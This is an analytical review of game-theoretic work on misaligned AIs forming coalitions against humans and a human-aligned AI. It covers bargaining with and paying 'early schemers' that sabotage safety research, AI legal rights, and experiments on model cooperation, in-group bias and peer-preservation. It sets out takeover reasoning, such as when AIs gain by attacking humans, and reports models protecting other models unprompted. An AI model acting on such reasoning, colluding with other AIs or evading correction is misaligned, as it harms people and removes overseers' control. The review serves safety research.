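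The weaker party in Mohseni's model is the human population, and the paper does not model a human-aligned AI as capable as the others. If H takes the humans' place in the formula, θ measures how well M1 and M2 can manage without H, and γ measures how much damage H could do to them in a fight.

Mohseni's pessimism about γ depends on AI output growing while humans' ability to do damage does not. But H's ability to do damage could grow along with the other AIs' output. If M1 and M2 needed nothing from H but would lose 30% of their output by fighting it, they could prefer a deal that left H up to 30%. This would not be mutualism, because M1 and M2 would be better off if H did not exist, but the humans H is aligned with might not mind.

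H is more vulnerable to a merger that makes M1 and M2 less dependent on it. Suppose M1 alone would lose 40% of its output without H's chips, but M1 and M2 together would lose only 5%. If H couldn't damage them, merging would cut the most H could get from 0.4 to 0.05. The fraction of output lost without H plays the same role here as H's marginal contribution does in the three-party game.

Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, the groups underbid each other until each gets only what it would have without a deal. Human-aligned AIs that all offered computing power could weaken one another in the same way, and would have to bargain jointly to avoid it.

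The outcome also depends on whom H serves. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. The elite stays above its old level without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. The rest of the population, which Mohseni assumes is weaker in bargaining and suffers more from conflict, needs an α of 0.81 when θ is only 0.5.

If H joins a full merger and the joint agent maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weight α on H's, the joint agent has exactly the payoff that Mohseni gives to a partly caring AI, so we can use the formula for care to calculate what a fixed weight would be worth to H's humans as the joint agent became more capable. Suppose H negotiates a weight of 0.9, s stays at 10, the other members' goals are linear, and nobody outside the merger can affect it. The joint agent then gives humans 22% of the resources at κ = 10,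 about 10% at κ = 33, and nothing once κ reaches 90. H would therefore be safer negotiating a fixed share of the resources than a fixed weight.

### Cheap humans, satiable goals and institutions

Mohseni argues that an AI that doesn't care about humans at all has no reason to support them, even if growth makes the resources they need too small a share for it to notice. This is right, but it does not show that an AI's care must be nearly perfect for it to support humans. The bound depends on κx_h, so if humans needed only a billionth of all resources, the α required of an AI with κ = 100 would be less than one in a million. Mohseni accepts that if the productivity of resources used by humans grew as fast as the AI's capability, the required care would stay below some level less than 1. Mohseni doubts this would happen because people will always need some land, food and energy.

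Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly predicts that if AIs held all power and had no reason to keep humans alive, they would let everyone die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But slight concern for humans might be enough to prevent this, and so might payment from other powerful parties. H could be one of those parties. Given a takeover, *Notes* puts the expected share of people killed at about 50% and the chance of extinction at about 25%.

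Survival is a lower standard than Mohseni's, and people may want more than consumption. Suppose they put half the weight in their payoff on being able to correct the AI, and nothing else could make up for losing that power entirely. An AI with all the bargaining power and a fully valued but bounded goal would then accept correction only if α were at least 0.17 when correction succeeds 10% of the time, and at least 0.64 when it succeeds 90% of the time. The AI must care more to accept more effective oversight, because it has more to lose.

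The objection that an AI's goals may be satiable weakens the claim about near-perfect care more. Suppose an AI values its output by the formula 1 − e^(−output/10), so that extra output soon adds almost nothing. If x_h = 0.1 and the AI has all the bargaining power, applying Mohseni's reasoning gives a required care of about 0.10 at κ = 10 and 0.0003 at κ = 100, so greater capability reduces the care required. Mohseni concedes the point in principle, and in the paper's simulations, no combination of parameters required α to be 0.9 or more when the value of the AI's goal did not grow with capability.

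Nobody knows which kind of goal advanced AIs will have. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, considers it quite plausible that unintended motivations will take few resources to satisfy, for example if an AI mainly wants high reward in training. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure sum and a 50/50 gamble. Newer models were mostly closer to risk-neutral, as an insatiable AI would be. But four frontier models became more cautious as the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, would give up 10% of the expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 24% at the highest. The money was imaginary, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim that such answers predict what an AI would do with real power.

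Developers might also be able to choose how risk-averse an AI is. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value resources by 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and α measures risk aversion, not care. Mohseni uses the same curve for human payoffs. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models on a written description of a risk-averse character. The two Gemma models came close to matching the behaviour of copies given the description in their prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. Nobody can safely test whether such training would hold when an AI had a real chance to seize power. *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that an AI almost certain of winning might rebel anyway, since risk aversion deters rebellion only when it is risky.

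Institutions might also protect humans, perhaps through laws that give AIs rights. Mohseni replies that an AI will respect such laws only while it would lose more than it gains by breaking them. If the laws still bind after humans have lost their leverage, something must be enforcing them, and humans then depend on whether the enforcer cares about them. This answer is convincing for a single AI facing humans, but with several AIs, the enforcer need not care about humans. As long as M1 and M2 stayed separate, M2 might punish M1 for robbing H because it feared being robbed next. This would make attacking H less attractive even if H could do no damage itself.

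## Offering misaligned AIs a better deal: contracts, payments and legal rights

In Mohseni's model, an AI may leave very little to humans who have no leverage over it. While humans still control money, computing power and courts, they can offer a misaligned AI something in return for its cooperation. Suppose M1 and M2 plan to act together against humans. The plan fails if M2 gets more by siding with H and its humans than M1 can give it, because M2 and H then form a blocking coalition. Writers on law and AI safety have proposed several such offers, from property rights to donations. In most of these proposals, humans deal with the misaligned AI directly, without H.

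### The price of winning M2 over

Suppose M1 promises M2 0.45 of everything at stake, and M2 is 90% confident that M1 will keep its promise. If M2 values resources in proportion to their amount, the promise is worth 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 to it. If M2 is only 60% confident that humans would keep theirs, humans must promise more than 0.405/0.6 = 0.675 to beat M1's offer. That is more than 1.5 times what M1 promised, only because M2 trusts humans less.

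| M2's trust in the human promise | Humans must offer more than |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.01, which is more than everything |
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.675 |
| 75% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.45 |

If humans offer 0.7, which is worth 0.42 to M2, M1 can counter by raising its promise to just 0.47. Suppose M2 and either partner could together secure 0.9, and the partner M2 rejects gets nothing. Humans can then offer at most 0.9, which is worth 0.54 to M2, and M1 can beat that with anything above 0.6. Humans can outbid M1 only if M2 trusts them more than it trusts M1. Even if M2 trusted them at 95%, they would have to offer more than 0.85 to beat M1's highest bid, leaving less than 0.05 for themselves. M1 may also get more chances to reply, as the rival nation did in the story of the tribe.

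Humans might do better by reducing M2's trust in M1. If they show M2 evidence that M1 plans to betray it, and M2's trust falls from 90% to 50%, a human offer of just over 0.375 beats M1's original promise.

### Contracts and property

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner can delete or retrain it and keep anything it earns, so a misaligned AI has little to lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate the danger with these payoffs:

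| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each.

A law against deleting AIs would not reliably solve this. Suppose owners could still make an AI work for them, but an obedient AI got 1,500 and humans got 3,500. The AI would prefer that to war, and humans would prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than the 1,000 it expects from war and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would also give up something for as long as the protection lasted, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

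Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. The proposal covers AIs of roughly human-level power, which could do catastrophic damage but might lose a war with humans. Although courts couldn't enforce an AI's promise not to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to sue, they could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

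Each such trade is small, but the two sides can repeat it, whereas a successful attack ends trade for good. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 that a one-sided attack would bring the attacker.

That total counts later gains at full value, but an AI might value them less. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the AI is patient enough. If the value of each trade falls by more than 0.06% from the one before, the total never reaches 5,000. With one trade a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year. A 20% yearly chance that trade will stop has the same effect, and companies often replace their models within a few years.

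Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to trade with an opponent that is about to attack. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should choose trade only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same, but if trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before AIs are strong enough to attack. Humans could still take everything such AIs produce, so sharing it would be evidence that humans intend to cooperate.

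Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single party. They suggest that copies of the first human-level AI might act as one, and that this AI might draw investment away from rivals. If M1 and M2 are separate, trade with humans reduces what they could get by attacking. For example, if that trade produces a tenth of all value and an attack would end it, M1 and M2 can get at most nine tenths of the value without humans. But courts would also enforce contracts between M1 and M2, which could make it easier for them to work together.

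If AIs owned property, courts could also treat M1 and M2 differently. The threat of punishment cannot deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it. In HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, Goldstein says that rights give AIs "skin in the game", and that a court could take some of an AI's property instead of destroying the AI. If M1 broke the law, a court could fine M1 and leave M2's property alone, so M2 would have less reason to join M1.

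### When rights no longer restrain an AI

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from humans and could overpower them while losing almost nothing. They expect few AIs to reach that point soon, because even an AI far more capable than humans may gain by leaving some work to them. Mohseni's reply to that argument applies here too.

Another objection is that a misaligned AI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that moderately powerful AIs without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so granting rights would at worst delay a war. They concede that a delay would make things worse if the AI used it to become strong enough to win easily.

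Suppose humans have a 50% chance of winning a war now but would certainly lose one later. If war is certain without rights, granting rights reduces the risk to humans as long as the chance that the AI outgrows them and attacks later is below 50%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 30%, granting rights helps only if the chance of a later attack is below 15%. The reply therefore depends heavily on the assumption that AIs without rights would attack.

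To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private. They would also forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence. Humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs much more than it would hurt people.

### Why a bargain might still fail

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the theory of war developed by Fearon and others to humans and AIs of similar power. The two sides could go to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything and the winner would take the rest. If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects to get an average of 52% of the original total by fighting, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. Such disagreements are likely because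 AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and building AIs that analyse information more as humans do.

Humans and AIs may also find it hard to agree on limits to a war. Countries can agree to spare each other's cities or stop at a river because both sides have cities and territory, which AIs may lack. Goldstein suggests giving AIs territory, making them citizens of existing countries or creating a democratic AI state. Citizenship would put AIs under a country's ordinary laws and courts, but no higher authority would enforce a treaty with an AI state.

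These difficulties may be smaller between M1 and M2, which could measure each other's abilities more accurately and have similar things to protect. An AI state might unite them further. Goldstein describes how AIs could begin with strikes, pool money for research, and later form police forces and collect taxes. Citizenship in several human countries seems more likely to keep M1 and M2 apart.

The hardest problem is that AIs would keep getting stronger. Suppose an AI would have a 30% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance in five years, and a war at either time would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total by fighting now. In five years, the AI could expect 0.64 from war, so it would not settle for less, and humans could get at most 0.36. If almost everything at stake lies in the future, humans do better to attack now. The AI would promise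 them 0.6 to prevent that, but it could not credibly commit to keeping the promise once it was stronger, which is the commitment problem that Powell describes.

Goldstein's remedy is to cap the growth of AI capabilities. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade also helps, because it creates wealth that a war would destroy. In this example, trade would have to add at least 0.2 to the total, even if humans received all the gain. Trade therefore makes up for a moderate shift in power more easily than for a sudden one.

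### Paying an early AI to change sides

Humans could also offer a deal to an AI that has no realistic chance of taking over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes this for "schemers", AIs that secretly work against their developers. In its fictional example, a company uses a misaligned AI to automate software engineering in March 2028. The AI is too weak to seize power but quietly sabotages safety research. Its more capable successor, released that December, then seizes power.

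Redwood Research proposes that the company offer the first AI a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report security flaws. It might also reveal the signals that its copies use to coordinate. The trustees would let the AI spend the money on anything harmless, but would probably hold most of it until the world was stable and better tools could show whether the AI had kept its word. The company would make the trustees' obligations as legally binding as it could.

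The proposal describes this as "kind of a coalitional game", in which the early AI (M2) can join either humans or the later AI (M1). Humans have an advantage because M1 does not exist yet and cannot negotiate. M2 can hope that M1 will share its goals or reward it for its help, but it has no guarantee. It might also try to shape M1's training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its own developers failed at the same task when they trained M2. If M2 thinks there is only a 10% chance that M1 will give it 0.45, and a 60% chance that humans will keep their promise, humans need to offer just over 0.075 instead of 0.675.

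A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* comments that AIs whose goals have diminishing returns to resources would accept extremely small payments. This is true if their alternative is a small chance of taking everything. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of gaining total control and thinks humans are 60% likely to honor a deal. It would accept about 1.7% of all resources if it valued them linearly, or about 0.03% if it valued them by their square root.

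Diminishing returns have the opposite effect when a trusted rival offers a large share. If M2 has square-root returns and thinks M1 is 90% likely to deliver a promised share of 0.45, it would turn down even a promise of everything from humans it thinks are 60% likely to deliver. Such an AI gains little from a larger share, so humans can't make up for low credibility by promising more.

There may be little time to make such a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a LessWrong post, warns that if AI improves very fast, developers may go almost directly from having an AI they can control without a deal to having one that no deal can satisfy. Humans may also dislike the early AI's values so much that they would rather risk facing the later one.

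Payment could backfire too. The post points out that people who care about the far future often spend money on influence now instead of saving it, and a misaligned AI might want to do the same. Redwood Research's trustees would refuse to fund anything harmful, but the longer they hold the money and the more uses they forbid, the less the offer is worth to M2.

Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes another risk, which is that an AI paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it has schemed may scheme more and keep the evidence to sell. Salib adds that an AI that exposes itself may end up worse off, because its developers may retrain it or decide not to release it. The payment therefore has to cover what the AI loses by confessing.

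### Making human promises believable

An AI has good reason to doubt that an offer is real, because researchers often put AIs in invented situations to see how they behave, and a company has a particular incentive to trick a misaligned AI into exposing itself. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two collaborators at Forethought, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, have proposed that companies adopt honesty policies. As Transformer explains, a company would attach a special tag to real offers and compensate any AI it had deceived during a safety test. The company would have to enforce this policy on itself, and the tag would be worthless if the company ever used it to lie.

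Being honest with AIs makes them harder to test, because many tests depend on deception. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests halting some research into implanting false beliefs in AIs, so that an AI can trust at least one source of information. It also suggests letting an AI try to implant such beliefs in a copy of itself. If the AI found this difficult, it would have more reason to think the offer was real. However, a company able to falsify the results could deceive the AI about the difficulty too.

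Even an honest company may be unable to keep its promises to an AI. A comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* points out that no company can guarantee resources to an old model in the distant future, and warns that such promises might make humans less credible. Governments may also object to a company negotiating with an AI it knows to be misaligned. Even if an AI is paid, somebody could seize the money from its bank account, and the public might not mind.

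*A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favours payments that humans make soon and cannot take back, in return for things they can check immediately. For example, an AI could demonstrate a hidden ability and receive computing time to use as it liked. Such a deal would require little trust between M2 and humans. But immediate payment works less well for the promise humans want most, that M2 will not join M1 later. Humans cannot verify that promise in advance, and once M2 has been paid, the payment gives it no further reason to keep its promise. Redwood Research's delayed payment gives M2 a continuing reason to want humans to stay in control, but only if M2 trusts them to pay.

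A human-aligned AI might help by checking a company's offer to a misaligned AI and explaining the terms. The misaligned AI would still have to consider whether humans could order a corrigible human-aligned AI to break the agreement. Legal rights could reassure the misaligned AI more, because a court might enforce the agreement even if the company changed its mind.

### What laboratories and governments have done

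As of late 2026, no government appears to have given AIs the right to own property or make contracts. The foundation and the honesty policies are still proposals. *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* says the infrastructure for such deals does not yet exist.

Researchers have kept at least one small bargain with an AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, let the company's model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model accepted a deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money changed the model's behaviour no more than letting it raise its objections with Fish.

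## What experiments with present-day models show

Greenblatt and Fish tested a bargain between one model and its developer. To unite without H, M1 and M2 would have to side with each other, and to merge they would also have to check each other's goals. Researchers have begun to study both behaviors in language models, though mostly for other reasons.

### Six agents form groups

Guo and colleagues had six agents form coalitions to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In every round, the agents saw the current grouping and stated whether they would rather stay or join another group, and one of them could move. A game ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 2,400 games, 400 for each of six methods of choosing groups.

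When the agents simply stated a preference, 41.8% of the games ended in a stable grouping. This rose to 58.4% when they reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when the prompt made them compare each group's skills, likely results and coordination costs. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to inconsistency. Agents with the plain prompt gave the same answer to a repeated question 64% of the time, compared with 86% for those with the detailed prompt. In one failed game, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group.

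Mixing models from different developers did little to reduce the stability of groupings. With the detailed prompt, groupings were stable in 81.2% of all-Claude games, 78.5% of all-GPT-4 games and 62.3% of all-Llama games. They were stable in 73.2% of mixed games, which is close to the average of those three rates.

"Stable" here means that no single agent wanted to move. Guo and colleagues did not check whether two agents would leave together, as M1 and M2 would leave H. The agents' choices also fit poorly with the payoffs. Under the paper's formula, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 working alone and less than 0.2 in any pair. Yet in one game that ended stably, a lone agent joined two others, cutting its payoff from 0.57 to about 0.04. The results therefore show how often stated preferences settled, not whether agents can find a coalition that serves them. The exact percentages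 also call for some caution, because *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same 73.2% and 58.4% for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents.

### Do models favour other AIs?

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito and colleagues tested whether models prefer things that other models describe. For each of 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films, they collected one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

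Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. The estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such preference. The models seem to share a preference for model-written text in general. That could hurt humans who write their own offers, but probably not a human-aligned AI, which would presumably write like other AIs.

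Models may also overrate AI as a subject, which is different from being loyal to other AIs. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when a job title was changed to an AI-related one.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) came closer to testing loyalty. They asked 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, questions with one correct answer. Each model also saw the answers of seven supposed participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched from their own answer to the wrong one. Without group labels, they did so 13.3% of the time.

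| How the prompt divided participants | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Two arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The models followed other AIs a little more than they followed unlabelled participants, but they did not significantly discount humans. They did discount AIs from another developer, and M1 and M2 might come from different developers. The largest gap came from a meaningless colour label, so the models may have been responding to any mention of groups rather than acting on a settled loyalty. When the models reasoned before answering, as an AI deciding whether to merge presumably would, the 13.3% figure fell to 6.7% and most of the group effects disappeared.

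There is stronger evidence that models sometimes act on each other's behalf. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, took actions to protect another model without being told to. Soffer and colleagues also cite an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents collaborated spontaneously and called themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". These cases make it more plausible that AIs would side with each other against humans. They are weaker evidence that AIs would exclude H, because a model that protects other AIs might protect H too.

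### Copies of one model and models from different developers

The LessWrong post about the tribe argued that AIs could cooperate because they reason alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea. Nine models played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar their opponent was to them, as a score from 0% to 100%. Without that score, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models defected every time at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less often at higher scores.

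The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, and self-interest can be enough to make a player cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that a player believes that if it changes its move, its opponent will make the same change with probability b. If both are defecting, the player expects 3b from switching to cooperation, which is more than the 1 it gets by staying put when b is above 1/3. If both are cooperating, it expects b + 5(1 − b) from switching to defection, which is less than the 3 it already gets when b is above 1/2.

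This kind of cooperation requires similar decision-making but not similar goals, so H could take part if its training resembled that of M1 and M2. It also gets harder as the number of players grows, as Kundu and colleagues found in a game with more than two players. Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would therefore have to make decisions much more alike than two players would, or have some other reason to trust each other.

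When the game lasts ten rounds, cooperation varies widely by developer and model version. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's smallest models became less cooperative over successive generations, while Google's Flash models became more so. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when its opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Affonso ran only one trial of each setting for the strongest models, so their individual figures are imprecise.

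Models do not generally seem to cooperate less when their partners come from different developers. The partner's behavior appears to matter more. Affonso found that cooperative models cooperated less when they faced defectors. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), different large models cooperated with each other as fully as with copies of themselves, but every pair that included one small, defecting model ended up in mutual defection. In preliminary results from *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) for the cooperative card game Hanabi, teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini with o4-mini scored between all-Grok 3 Mini teams and all-o4-mini teams.

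In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that knew they were playing a copy of themselves did better when both had to make the same choice, but often did worse when they had to take different roles. Copies that reason identically have no obvious way to decide which of them should take which role.

A merger requires compromise as well as cooperation. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of models with different attitudes to risk moved towards each other's preferences when making joint decisions. The models gave their partner's preferences less weight than people do, and compromised more when doing so increased their rewards. This result fits the assumption that M1 and M2 would compromise for gain, but the researchers had assigned the attitudes to risk through written personas.

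### How well anyone can check a model's goals

Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to judge each other's trustworthiness in ways that humans cannot. Today, even a developer with full access to its own model has only indirect evidence of the model's goals.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. None of this evidence comes from reading a model's goals directly from its network. The company acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations.

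Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

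To merge, M1 would also have to know what M2 wants and whether M2's proposed successor would pursue the compromise. Suppose M1 thinks there is a 30% chance that M2 plans to cheat, and has a test that catches 80% of cheats and never flags an honest partner. If M2 passes, the chance that it is a cheat falls to about 8%. If cheats recognise the test and it catches only 40% of them, the chance falls only to about 20%. Suppose also that an honest merger would give M1 50% of everything, a dishonest one nothing, and a fight 40% on average. M1 should merge if M2 passes the better test, because merging would then give it 46% on average, but not if M2 passes the worse one, because merging would then give it slightly less than 40%.

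Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, are working on this weakness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why one group of them now favours practical problems. Its main example is work at Anthropic that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing to make the model less aware that it was being tested. This can make a test more informative, but it doesn't fully reveal the model's goals.

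Current models also seem to be poor judges of each other. When Kundu and colleagues let models compare their own reasoning with another model's, the models consistently rated the two as highly similar. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise. An AI might therefore merge with a partner it had badly misjudged.

More capable AIs may become much better at this, and M1 and M2 might benefit more than H. But H could have one advantage, because its developers could show the other AIs its training records, which would describe its actual goals. M2's records would be a poor guide to its goals, which are not the ones its developers intended.

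### Merging weights and merging goals

Engineers routinely merge models by averaging their weights. This usually works only if the models have the same structure and were trained from the same original model, because otherwise a given unit may have a different function in each network.

Averaging the weights of two networks can change the output even when both networks compute the same thing. For example, one small network has a first unit that passes on x and a second that passes on y, and it outputs 3x + y. Another network has the two units in the opposite order and gives the same output. Averaging all the weights makes each unit pass on (x + y)/2 and multiplies each by 2, so the output becomes 2x + 2y. If x and y measured how well an action served two goals, two AIs that both gave the first goal three times as much weight as the second would have produced a successor that weighted them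 equally.

Averaging two models' weights can work better when the models are closely related. If engineers train two copies of one model for different rewards, the model made by averaging their weights sometimes strikes a compromise between the two rewards. This is the closest existing thing to a merger of goals, but the engineers choose the mixture, and neither model agrees to anything or gives up resources.

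A merger in Dai's sense would have to pass a stricter test. If M1 and M2 agreed on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their successor should accept a loss of 1 on M1's scale whenever it gained more than 1.5 on M2's, including in unfamiliar situations and when nobody could correct it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether misaligned AIs would exclude a human-aligned one. In most of the games above, researchers told the agents what counted as a good result, and the agents played for points. A model prompted to pursue paperclips stops pursuing them when the prompt changes. Its choices mainly reflect its predictions of how such an agent would behave.

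A better experiment would train the goals of M1, M2 and H into three models and check that the goals persist under different prompts. The models would bargain over computing time that each could spend on its own goal. In the simplest version, any two could take all the time, so each model should be left out in a third of the games if alignment makes no difference. Over 400 games, the standard error would be about 2.4 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain an exclusion rate of 40% for H. Researchers could then replace H with a third misaligned AI. If M1 and M2 left out the replacement just as often, H's alignment would not explain why they excluded it.

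Researchers could test the theory more closely by using the payoffs of the three-party game with a = 0.9 and b = c = 0.5, and checking whether all three join and H's share stays within its ceiling. They could also imitate corrigibility by having a human overseer cancel some of the deals that include H, and check whether M1 and M2 start to exclude H when the risk of cancellation reaches the predicted 10%.

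*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) offers a way to measure favouritism directly. In it, 64 agents divide payoffs between their own group and a group they believe to be human, and the experiment varies how much one side must lose for the other to gain. If the recipients were M2 and H instead, the same method would show how much M1 would sacrifice to favour one over the other.

The prizes would still be tiny compared with control of the world's resources. Capable models might also detect that they were in an experiment and include H because they predicted that the researchers would approve.
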